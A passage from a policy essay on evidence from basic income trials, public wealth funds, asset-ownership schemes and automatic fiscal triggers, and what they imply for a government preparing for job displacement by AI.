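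The original researchers stood by their conclusion in their 1983 final report, but the later work makes it hard to defend. The first result came early enough to affect legislation, and the main correction came a decade later. A government that hurries its researchers risks acting on more findings that later need correcting.

### Recent trials

Modern trials have been faster, partly because researchers can use administrative records and online surveys, but the large ones still take more than three years.

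| Trial | Payments began | Main results | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seattle and Denver** | Late 1970 | 1983 | About 13 years |
| **Finland** | January 2017 | May 2020 | 3 years 4 months |
| **Illinois and Texas** | November 2020 | July 2024, revised January 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| **Kenya** | Around the start of 2018 | 2023, for roughly the first two years | More than 5 years |

Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, whether or not they found work, according to Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020). Finland Toolbox's *Finland's Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018* reports that recipients worked an average of 78 days in the year from November 2017, six more than the comparison group. Recipients also reported less mental strain. In 2018, halfway through the trial, the government introduced new rules for unemployed people, known as the activation model.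 The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) says the change makes the employment result hard to interpret.

The most careful American trial of a basic income began as a response to technological change. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, recount that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2016 that the country might need a basic income and should test one first. He later helped fund the trial. Its first results on employment came more than eight years after his proposal.

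Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. In the paper's 2026 revision, recipients' income apart from the payments was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. Their labor market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower, and they worked one to two hours less a week. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, did not find better jobs, and reported greater well-being only in the first year. Riddell and Riddell cite a 2.0-point drop in participation from the 2024 version, so the estimate roughly doubled in revision. ChatGPT was released two years into the payments.

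This was one of 122 American basic income pilots that began between 2017 and 2025, but most of the others offer little reliable evidence on work. Corinth and Mayhew found that only 30 had assigned people randomly and published employment results. Half of those paid 151 people or fewer, and on average more than a third of participants dropped out. The estimated effects on employment ranged from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 20. The average was a rise of 0.8 points, but the four largest trials averaged a fall of 3.2. The 122 pilots paid out about $481 million in total, enough to cover the payments in 13 trials as large as the one in Illinois and Texas.

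The Kenyan trial, run by the charity GiveDirectly with Abhijit Banerjee and other economists, is by far the longest. Every adult in 44 villages receives about 75 cents a day for twelve years, until around 2030. Adults in another 80 villages received the same amount for two years, those in 71 villages received a single payment of about $500, and those in 100 villages received nothing. In their 2023 paper, Banerjee and colleagues found no overall fall in work, although people moved from wage labor to running their own businesses.

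A trial in rural Kenya promised one group payments for two years and another group payments for twelve. After two years, both groups had received the same amount of money, but the people who expected ten more years of payments had started more businesses. Short trials can therefore misjudge the effects of a permanent income, at least in that setting. The researchers could detect this without waiting for the trial to end because they promised years of payments and measured the effects early.

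### When trials did shape a national law

American welfare reform in the 1990s shows that trials can influence a large reform. Federal officials could waive national rules to let a state test changes to Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which mostly paid single mothers. From the late 1980s, they usually required the state to evaluate the changes by random assignment. By 1996, more than 40 states had waivers.

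State trials, with and without waivers, made work requirements look practical. The best-known results came from Riverside County, California, where officials pressed welfare recipients to take a job quickly. A 1994 report by the research organization MDRC found that the program had raised participants' earnings by about half over three years and cut their welfare payments by about 15 percent. Other counties in the same study had smaller effects. In August 1996, Congress replaced the existing federal welfare program with one that required work, limited most families to five years of federally funded aid, and gave each state a fixed grant.

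Much less was known about the last two changes. Congress adopted time limits before researchers could follow many families after they reached a limit. Florida had started a trial of time limits in 1994, but its final results didn't come out until 2000, and Connecticut's came out in 2002.

No state had tested the fixed grant that Congress introduced in 1996. Federal funding had previously risen when more families qualified, but it now stayed at about $16.5 billion a year while prices rose, and states could spend it on many things besides cash aid. When unemployment doubled after 2007, the number of families receiving aid grew only modestly. The trials had also followed people who were already on welfare or applying for it, so they largely missed families whom the new rules discouraged from applying. The number of families on welfare fell by more than half within five years of the 1996 change,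 far more than one would have predicted from the trials, though a strong economy and larger tax credits for low-paid workers contributed.

The states had learned a lot about getting people into jobs when jobs were available, but little about how the new system would work when jobs were scarce, which matters more if AI displaces many workers.

### Why today's results may not hold in an AI economy

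Small trials leave wages unchanged, but a national program might not. Suppose a payment makes people offer *s* percent less labor at any given wage. In a small trial, recipients simply work *s* percent less. If everyone gets the payment, employers compete for fewer workers and raise wages, which draws some people back. If a 1 percent rise in wages makes people offer *a* percent more labor and makes employers want *b* percent less, employment falls by

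*sb* / (*a* + *b*)

With *s* at 4 and both *a* and *b* at 0.5, employment falls by 2 percent, half as much as in the trial, and wages rise by 4 percent. But if AI can easily replace the people who leave, employers have little reason to raise wages. With *b* at 4.5, employment falls by 3.6 percent and wages rise by only 0.8 percent.

The result changes again if there are too few jobs. Suppose 1,000 people want to work and there are 700 jobs. If a basic income leads 40 employed people to quit, 40 of the unemployed can take their places, and employment stays at 700. A trial in today's economy would record those 40 departures as lost work. Researchers have most often measured the effect of a basic income on work, but that effect would matter much less if demand for labor were far lower.

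A government in that economy would need to know whether people can live well on a payment for many years, and existing trials provide little evidence on this. In Illinois and Texas, the $12,000 a year came on top of an average household income of about $29,900, so it supplemented wages rather than replacing them. The 1,000 recipients were spread over 19 counties, too few to affect rents. Charities funded the payments, so the trial could not show how people would respond to the taxes that a national program would need.

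Temporary payments may also produce a different response from permanent ones. Moffitt explains that a temporary trial could overstate or understate the effect on work, since some people take time off while the money lasts and others keep a job because they know the money will stop. In Seattle and Denver, families enrolled for five years reduced their work substantially more than those enrolled for three, so most of the experiments probably understated the effect of a permanent program. Corinth and Mayhew add that a permanent, universal income could change education and social norms about work, changes that a short trial can't measure.

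How much this matters depends on how far AI reduces demand for labor. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues analyze, unemployment ends up 2 percentage points higher and labor force participation 4 points lower. Most people who wanted a job could still find one, so today's trials would predict fairly well how people respond to payments. Those predictions would be poor if AI performed every essential task, as in the future that Growiec and colleagues model.

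### Could better trials help?

Paying everyone in a community lets researchers observe local prices, wages and customs. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied one-time grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households in rural Kenya and found local prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. This is reassuring about inflation, but the money came from abroad, and prices in an American city short of housing could respond very differently.

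The Manitoba experiment offered payments to every low-income family in the town of Dauphin. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017) estimated that labor market participation fell by about 11 percentage points, and attributed nearly a third of the fall to living in a community where everyone was eligible. But Dauphin is only one town, and something else may have changed there at the same time. A reliable trial would have to randomly assign many towns to receive payments or not, which would cost far more.

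Researchers could also choose places where jobs are already scarce. This happened by accident in Gary, where steel companies laid off many workers early in the experiment. Moffitt reports that families receiving payments returned to work more slowly as the local economy recovered, probably because they used the money as a form of unemployment insurance. The Seattle experiment also ran into a slump, but its planners treated this as a problem and added Denver, where jobs were plentiful. A trial meant to prepare for AI would need both kinds of place.

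A government could save time by enrolling people before they need help. Suppose it recruits 20,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI and promises a random half of them wage insurance or a basic income if they are laid off. If 2 percent lose their jobs in a year, each group will have about 200 laid-off workers, and chance alone could produce a gap of 10 percentage points in how many find new work. If 10 percent lose their jobs, each group will have about 1,000, and the gap that chance could produce falls to about 4 points. The trial would cost little while layoffs were rare and become more precise as they became more common. It would still take at least a year to learn whether people kept their new jobs, and the trial could not show the effects of the taxes needed for a national program.

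In 2026, alongside its economic policy framework, Anthropic announced that it would commit $200 million to a fund for large research trials and evaluations of promising policies. The company has a conflict of interest because the results could affect how governments tax and regulate AI companies, so researchers would need the freedom to publish whatever they find. The payments in the Illinois and Texas trial cost $36 million, so $200 million could cover about five trials of that size before any spending on staff and surveys. If the money were divided among dozens of small pilots, most of the estimates would be too imprecise to show whether the policies work.

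## Can ownership of capital be spread gradually?

Basic income trials give people money without changing who owns capital. If AI moves a large part of national income from wages to capital, a government could keep taxing the owners to fund such payments or give the public some of the capital. It could transfer that capital under a single law or build up public holdings over decades.

### How much control would citizens have?

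Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. A basic income gives them little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies but own no part of those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it collects dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens the shares directly, so they can vote and collect dividends without relying on the state to do it for them.

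The ranking has exceptions, since a democratic government that used a large fund's votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders would. Trammell and Ho also imagine citizens owning particular machines, each with a switch that lets its owner shut it down. Once machines did the work, the switches would preserve something like the power workers now have to halt production by striking. Trammell and Ho present this as an extreme example of control and warn that it would carry immense risks if done badly.

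A government could instead pay people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted to. Trammell and Ho see three reasons why it might provide shares anyway. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership might give a few people too much political influence, in which case spreading it would benefit everyone. Large funds can also invest more cheaply than individuals and buy into private companies that most individuals can't.

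### Does waiting close the option?

The argument for acting early is that redistribution may become politically impossible. As income shifts to capital, owners have more money to spend on politics, and workers lose the power to strike. A law that could pass today might fail in ten years, when people need it. Nobody knows how large this risk is, but if each year of waiting carried a 5 percent chance of permanently losing the option, the chance of losing it within ten years would be about 40 percent.

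Dynan and colleagues quote *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) in support of this argument, but the essay describes the argument mainly to answer it. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. They also think people could keep a say in government after their labor had lost its value, although they don't expect this to happen by default.

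Rich countries already support the elderly and others whose labor earns little, which is another reason to doubt that the option will close. Trammell and Ho explain why such support can last even if no one needs the recipients' work. Each rich taxpayer helps to fund a legal system that makes the other rich taxpayers pay, so none of them can easily stop paying alone.

This precedent is weaker than it looks. Pensioners vote in large numbers, they paid taxes when they worked, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. Young adults who had never found work would probably have none of these advantages. Today's transfers also exist in democracies where most voters work or used to, so we can't infer from them what would happen if most people had no prospect of a job.

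The option could also disappear because capital can move between countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines in place but makes all new investments in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country in around a decade. If AI raised the return to 100 percent, this would take less than a year. A state that already owned shares in the investor's companies would keep collecting dividends wherever they built their machines. This reason for early ownership applies even in a healthy democracy.

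### Alaska and Norway

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Permanent Fund, and legislators can't spend the principal. The legislature's first dividend plan would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck this plan down in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers, and the state replaced it with $1,000 for everyone before anyone had come to depend on the original design.

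Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to have reduced employment. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had matched it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. They suggest that some people worked less, but residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs in shops and services. A trial that pays a few people in each town would miss those jobs. But the dividend is far too small to live on, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of a full basic income.

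Alaskans defended the dividend strongly for decades. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no right to a dividend that legislators had not approved that year. The fund is now worth over $120,000 per resident, and this year's dividend was about 1 percent of that.

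Norway built its fund in small steps. Parliament created it in 1990, but the government made no deposit until 1996, when it had a budget surplus. The fund held only bonds until 1998, then put 40 percent of its money into shares, and later governments raised the target to 60 and then 70 percent. Since 2001, a guideline has limited average withdrawals to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government first estimated at 4 percent a year and now estimates at 3.

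The fund now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). An American fund of the same size per person would need about $130 trillion, roughly four times what the US economy produces in a year.

Alaska and Norway could both start their funds without taking anything from private owners, because they saved income from oil that the state already controlled. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to copying them for AI. He argues that the US government doesn't own the AI companies' profits and runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow, tax or take shares to start a fund.

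### Britain's Child Trust Fund

Britain tried giving assets to individuals. From 2005, the government sent parents a £250 voucher, or £500 for poorer families, to invest for each child born since September 2002. If parents did nothing for a year, the tax authority opened an account and invested the money. Children could not withdraw the money until they turned 18, and could then spend it on anything.

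The coalition government that took office in 2010 wanted to reduce the deficit, and the Child Trust Fund cost about £500 million a year. The government cut the payments that summer and closed the program to children born after January 2, 2011. About 6 million children kept their accounts, but the state made no similar payments to children born later.

Accounts that children already hold are hard to take back, but a program that gives shares only to newborns is easy to stop, because the children who would lose out have not been born and their parents have nothing to defend. One such program ended after eight years, leaving most of the population without an account.

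Although the accounts were automatic, more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed their money by 2024, an average of about £2,200 each. Many of them probably didn't know the accounts existed.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

In the 1970s Swedish unions pursued equal pay for similar work across the whole economy. This restrained wages at the most profitable companies, which left more money for their shareholders. Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the main union federation, proposed a remedy that the federation adopted in 1976. Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to union-controlled funds.

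The plan changed little in any one year. If a company earned 10 percent on its shareholders' capital, it would issue new shares worth 2 percent of that capital. After *n* years the original shareholders would own

1 / 1.02ⁿ

of the company, which falls to one half after 35 years. Opponents could do this calculation too. They saw a plan to end private control of Swedish industry and fought it accordingly. Lindblom thought small steps provoked less opposition because each one put little at stake, but that doesn't help when the law sets out every step in advance.

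The Social Democrats lost power in 1976 for the first time in 44 years, partly because of the plan, though nuclear power was also a major issue. After returning to government, they passed a much weaker version in December 1983, despite a march through Stockholm by tens of thousands of business owners and supporters who opposed it. Five regional funds used the proceeds of a profits tax and a small payroll charge to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold 8 percent or more of the votes in a listed company, and new contributions would stop in 1990.

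A center-right government elected in 1991 abolished Sweden's wage-earner funds, and much of the money went to foundations for scientific research. The funds had few defenders because no worker owned a personal share or received a dividend, whereas Alaska's dividend had many because it was paid directly to residents.

### Vouchers in the Czech Republic and Russia

Former communist countries went much further and offered shares in state companies to almost every adult within a few years. In 1992 Czechs could buy a book of vouchers for about a week's wages and use them to bid for shares. Most people knew little about the companies, so many handed their vouchers to investment funds. One of the most popular funds belonged to Viktor Kožený, who promised to pay back ten times the price of the book after a year.

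Investment funds collected about 70 percent of the vouchers in the first round. Many of the biggest funds were run by banks in which the state still held large stakes. These banks also lent to the companies their funds owned, so they had little reason to force failing companies to change. Managers at other funds and companies sold assets cheaply to firms they controlled, a practice Czechs called "tunneling". The country had no independent securities regulator until 1998. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

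From October 1992, Russia gave nearly 150 million people one voucher each and let them sell it immediately. Inflation was destroying savings, and many people sold for cash when a voucher fetched less than $10. The rules also let managers and workers buy a majority of their own company on favorable terms, and by 1994 they held about two thirds of the shares in a typical privatized company. Managers then bought out many of the workers. The largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which banks lent the government money against its stakes in about a dozen large companies, including oil and metals producers. The government didn't repay, and the banks' owners took the stakes at low prices.

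Voucher privatization and investor protection were complementary reforms, but both countries introduced the vouchers first. People who needed money also had good reason to sell quickly. Trammell and Patel think governments in a fully automated economy might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, since someone who had spent it all could never earn it back. Such a limit would have prevented most of the early sales in Russia, but it would also have kept hungry families from selling their only asset.

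### How slowly small accounts grow

The United States has begun to give shares to children. A law of July 4, 2025 created Trump accounts. The federal government makes a one-time payment of $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 through 2028, which the Treasury Department and the IRS describe as a pilot program. The money goes into low-cost index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, according to ABC13 Houston's *Millions have signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026).

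If shares earn 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years and $4,300 in 30. After 30 years, an owner who spent only the returns would have $216 a year. AI could raise returns greatly, so the table also shows results for higher rates.

| Yearly return after inflation | $1,000 after 18 years | $1,000 after 30 years | Yearly income from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 percent** | $2,400 | $4,300 | $216 |
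| **10 percent** | $5,600 | $17,400 | $1,745 |
| **20 percent** | $26,600 | $237,400 | $47,500 |

If investments returned 20 percent a year for three decades, a small account opened at birth would grow enough to provide a comfortable income. Existing fortunes would grow at the same rate, so someone who started with $1 million would have $237 million, and the ratio between their wealth and the account holder's would not change. The accounts would also do nothing for someone who was already 40 when the program began.

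Larger accounts would be expensive but possible. An account must hold $300,000 to provide $15,000 a year at a 5 percent return. It would reach that by age 18 if it started with about $125,000 at birth. With 3.6 million births a year, these deposits would cost about $450 billion annually, less than a tenth of the cost of paying everyone that income now. The first payments would come 18 years later, and it would take more than 60 years for the whole working-age population to have accounts. A government that expected AI to displace many people within ten years would need another program for everyone already born.

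The accounts may also widen the gap between rich and poor children. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a 5 percent return, a child whose parents added the full amount every year for 18 years would have about $143,000, roughly 60 times as much as a child with only the federal payment. Once the owner turns 18, the rules of an ordinary retirement account generally apply. These penalize most early withdrawals, so the money would be of limited use to a 25-year-old who could not find work.

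Most eligible children have not received the $1,000. The Treasury finished creating accounts for more than 60 million children on October 1, but a parent must claim the account before the government pays, as *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) explains. EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal estimate that about 1.7 million children, a quarter of those eligible, had received the payment by early December. In a September survey, 55 percent of eligible parents knew about the accounts and 5 percent had opened one. Britain avoided this problem by investing the money for children whose parents did nothing.

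By December 1 the accounts held over $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). Only about $1.7 billion of that can have come from federal payments, if the newspaper's estimate is right. Friends and relatives gave more than $1 billion, and a $6.25 billion pledge by the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan probably accounts for much of the rest. Congress could easily correct the program by making the payment automatic, increasing it for poor families or extending it beyond 2028. It could also let the payment expire, as Britain did.

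### Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much faster transfer. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent dividend would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. To pay each person $15,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need to be about 15 times as large.

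President Trump has also shown interest. In June he spoke of giving the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for doing so. Trump had ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a general sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven notes that an executive order can't create one.

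OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to a US fund, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). At the valuations Sanders uses, these shares would be worth $700 billion and could pay each American about $100 a year.

On August 30, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes expanding Britain's existing Sovereign AI Fund so that the state takes a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help a company succeed. Byrne cites a King's College London poll in which 65 percent of people expected AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent expected everyone to share them fairly.

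#### What would the public pay?

A government that buys shares at the market price pays for the profits that investors already expect. If it borrows $1 trillion at 2 percent after inflation and earns 5 percent on the shares, it gains $30 billion a year, or less than $90 per American. If the shares fall by 40 percent, it owes $400 billion more than they are worth. Dynan and colleagues call borrowing to buy shares a leveraged bet and compare it to Japan's public finances.

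The bet may still make sense as insurance. If AI makes capital far more profitable than investors expect, the shares will pay more just when wages are falling. The dividends matter more than the share price. Trammell and Patel note that share prices could fall even while dividends rise, so a fund that plans to sell its shares to pay citizens takes a different risk from one that plans to hold them.

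Sanders would avoid paying for the shares by taking them as a tax. His office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but citizens would still receive smaller dividends if the companies did badly. The greater risk is to future investment. AI companies need to raise enormous sums for data centers, and investors who have lost half of their holdings may worry that it will happen again. Calling the tax "one-time" would not fully reassure them, because a later Congress could impose another.

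Byrne's proposal handles the problem of price better, because the British state would offer something valuable in return. Byrne reports that 315 data center projects had applied to connect to the electricity grid, and that companies such as Microsoft were receiving connection dates as late as 2033. A government that can speed up connections could ask for shares in exchange, much as Alaska charges royalties for its oil. The fund would grow only as fast as companies wanted what the state offered, and some might build in another country.

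Altman's proposal might have a hidden drawback. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want the government as a shareholder because it would then be reluctant to regulate them or let them fail. A five percent stake would not be worth it for the public if it shielded the companies from the law.

#### Which companies should a fund own?

A fund that owns only AI companies depends on those companies keeping the profits from AI, which they may not do. Competition could push down the price of AI services, and most of the gains could then go to the banks, retailers and manufacturers that use them. Norway's fund holds thousands of foreign companies because the country's income already depended too much on one industry.

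An index fund spreads risk and already includes a lot of AI. Zuckerman points out that seven technology companies with large AI investments make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But index funds can't buy shares in a company until it goes public. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent recently. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public and could each be worth more than $1 trillion when they do. Most of the gains up to that point will have gone to their early investors. A public fund could invest earlier, but Dynan and colleagues warn that this would be complicated and could produce embarrassing losses.

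A special tax on AI companies also requires a legal definition of an AI company. Leddy reports that Sanders's bill would cover businesses with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" would include developing or selling a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year. Covered companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to split in two, and the two resulting companies could not share directors or lend to each other.

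This would be very hard to apply. If a search engine uses an AI model to answer questions and sells advertisements beside the answers, it isn't clear which of the two new companies should keep the advertising revenue. A bank that used its own small model to replace thousands of clerks might owe nothing, although it had displaced more workers than many AI companies had.

A small levy on all large companies would remove the need for a definition. Suppose each company had to issue new shares worth 1 percent of its value to a public fund every year. The fund would own 9.5 percent of each company after ten years and 18 percent after twenty. The government could stop the levy in any year and keep the shares it had, or raise the rate if the capital share rose. This is Meidner's method at half the speed, and opponents would point out that the fund would own half of each company after 70 years. Congress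 could answer them by capping the fund's stake from the start at, say, 20 percent.

#### Who would vote the shares?

Sanders wants the public's shares to give it power as well as income. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. They could use the shares' votes to block decisions that harmed the public. With half the votes in every large AI company, the commissioners would be among the most powerful people in the country, and a president who gained control of the commission would also control the industry. DeHaven objects that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can't do so neutrally if it also owns them.

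A fund that never voted would avoid this, though Dynan and colleagues expect that even policymakers who prefer such a fund would worry that the rule might erode over time. A non-voting fund would also give up much of what makes ownership different from a tax. It would still collect dividends from companies that moved abroad, but citizens would have no more say over the machines than under a basic income. Individual accounts don't automatically give citizens a say either, because the managers of an index fund normally vote its shares. A child with a Trump account owns a small part of hundreds of companies but can't vote in any of them.

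## Can laws be written to adjust by themselves?

Congress could pass a law now for a public fund that would start buying stock only if the capital share of income rose above a set level. Dynan and colleagues suggest this and a program for displaced workers that would begin if unemployment stayed above a threshold. Both laws would contain an automatic trigger, a rule that starts, enlarges or ends a policy when a measured quantity crosses a set level.

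Triggers combine both approaches to reform. Legislators design the response in advance, as in a comprehensive plan, but events determine whether and when the government uses it. Legislators can settle their arguments, and officials can build the payment system, before an emergency. According to Claudia Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the US tax agency estimated in 2008 that it needed 60 days to program its computers for stimulus payments after Congress had settled the details.

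The designer of a self-adjusting law has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, what the government will do and when it will stop. Delays in the data limit how soon help can start. The table shows these features for an American unemployment program, Sahm's proposed recession payments and Sweden's public pensions.

| | Extended Benefits (standard rule) | Sahm's proposed payments | Swedish pensions |
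|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantity measured** | Share of insured workers drawing regular unemployment benefits, averaged over 13 weeks | National unemployment rate, averaged over 3 months | The pension system's assets divided by what it owes its members |
| **Threshold** | At least 5 percent, and at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks of the past two years | 0.5 percentage points above its low in the past 12 months | Below 1 |
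| **Delay in the data** | About 3 weeks | About a month | More than a year |
| **Response** | 13 more weeks of benefits | Payments to individuals totaling 0.7 percent of GDP | Pensions grow more slowly or fall |
| **Ending rule** | Ends when either condition fails, after at least 13 weeks | Ends after a year unless unemployment has risen by 2 points | Ends when pensions have returned to their normal path |

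### How Extended Benefits stop while unemployment is high

Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 to lengthen unemployment insurance when jobs are scarce. The standard rule in the table dates from 1982 (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* explains that when a state no longer meets the conditions, the extended payments stop for everyone, even people partway through their extra weeks.

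The comparison with earlier years, known as a lookback, began largely as a statistical shortcut. Unemployment claims rise and fall with the seasons, and Wenger and Walters (2006) explain in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)* that adjusting each state's weekly figures for this was difficult and expensive. Comparing a week with the same week in earlier years avoided the need for adjustment, but it also made the program respond to rising unemployment rather than high unemployment.

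Suppose a state's insured unemployment rate has been 4 percent for years, then jumps to 8 percent and stays there. In the first year, the rate is 200 percent of the average for the two previous years. In the second year, that average is 6 percent, so the ratio falls to 133 percent. In the third year, the average is 8 percent and the ratio is 100 percent, so the extra benefits stop even though the unemployment rate is still 8 percent.

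A slow rise may never start the benefits at all. If the rate *r* climbs steadily by *d* points a year, the average for the two previous years is *r* − 1.5*d*, and the lookback condition is

*r* / (*r* − 1.5*d*) ≥ 1.2

which means that *r* can be at most 9*d*. The rate must also be at least 5 percent, so a state can meet both conditions only if *d* is at least 0.56. If insured unemployment rose from 4 percent by half a point a year, it would reach 8 percent after eight years without ever starting the extra benefits.

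Most states have adopted an optional rule that provides the benefits whenever the insured rate reaches 6 percent, regardless of the rate in earlier years. This rule would work in both examples, but insured rates seldom get that high because many unemployed people don't claim benefits. States may also use the total unemployment rate, which counts everyone looking for work. That option has a 6.5 percent threshold and its own lookback.

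The lookback ended benefits early after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress anticipated this and temporarily let states compare their unemployment with three earlier years instead of two, but unemployment stayed high for even longer. In 2012, more than 400,000 people in 25 states with high unemployment lost their extra benefits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Idaho was the last state to lose them, with unemployment at 7.7 percent (*Extended Benefits Come to an End with Unemployment Still High*).

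One remedy is to keep paying benefits until unemployment falls to a set level. The Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* calculates that if benefits had ended only when unemployment fell to 6 percent, 27 more states would have offered them in 2014 and 7 more in 2016. With a 5 percent threshold, 37 more states would have offered them in 2014 and 21 more in 2016.

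Longer benefits raise unemployment, but the effect seems to shrink as benefits get longer. Acosta and colleagues compared states that had chosen different optional rules. They found that a 13-week extension raised unemployment by about 0.28 percentage points where benefits had lasted less than 60 weeks, but had almost no effect where they had already lasted longer.

An ending level would still be a poor fit for lasting displacement, because a benefit meant to be temporary might never end. A better rule would do the opposite of the lookback and change the type of help as high unemployment continued. For example, a state could pay extra weeks of benefits for the first two years, then offer long retraining and wage insurance in the third year.

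### Measuring the wrong thing

The insured rate is also flawed because it counts only people on regular benefits, so someone who moves on to extended benefits drops out of it. Long-term unemployment can therefore lower the rate and end the extended benefits meant for the long-term unemployed.

Bell, Hedin and colleagues, in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (2021), found that this flaw ended Extended Benefits during the pandemic in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people were receiving them. In Minnesota the official rate fell to 4.80 percent in December 2020, just below the threshold. It would have been 7.41 percent and rising if it had included people on extended benefits. The rate did include people on Extended Benefits until the early 1980s, when Congress removed them as part of a package of cuts. Counting them again would be an easy correction.

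The total unemployment rate avoids this flaw but leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues analyze, more of the people who lose work leave the labor force than become unemployed. A trigger for AI could instead use the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which falls in both cases. Anthropic (2026) would keep unemployment as the main trigger but also watch labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income.

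### The Sahm rule and the false alarm of 2024

Sahm wanted the government to send people money early in a recession, before Congress had time to act, so she needed a signal that was fast and rarely wrong. Her rule takes the average unemployment rate over the past three months and subtracts the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. If the difference is at least 0.5 percentage points, payments begin.

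The rule would have started payments in each of the six recessions between 1970 and 2018, on average within three months of the start, and never at any other time. Sahm used a change in unemployment rather than a fixed level because the normal level shifts over time. Payments would continue after the first year only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 points, and would shrink as it came down. If it had been 5 percent before the recession, peaked at 10 and fallen to 9, they would be

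(9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2) = 2/3

of the original amount.

In July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3 percent, up from 3.4 percent in April 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024)). The three-month average was 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60 (DatasetIQ, *The Sahm Rule Explained*). Sahm said on the day the figures were released that she was not concerned about an immediate recession (Daniel (2024), *This recession indicator is flashing red*). She had already warned that the Sahm rule was probably overstating the weakness, because immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had changed how many people were looking for work (Fortune (2024)). By April 2026 the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025.

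If Sahm's proposal had been law, the government would have paid out about $200 billion, or nearly $700 per adult, while the economy was growing. AEI, a conservative think tank, pointed out at the time that several Democratic bills would also have released large stimulus benefits immediately.

One safeguard, from Sahm's own paper, is to have the trigger start a vote in Congress instead of the payments themselves. The amounts and the computer systems would be ready, so money would still go out quickly after a yes vote, but Congress could also delay or refuse. Another is to make payments larger when the problem is worse. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*, simulated payments that depended on how far unemployment was above normal and stopped when it fell below 5 percent. Unemployment never reached 5 percent in 2024, so a rule like this would have paid little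 or nothing.

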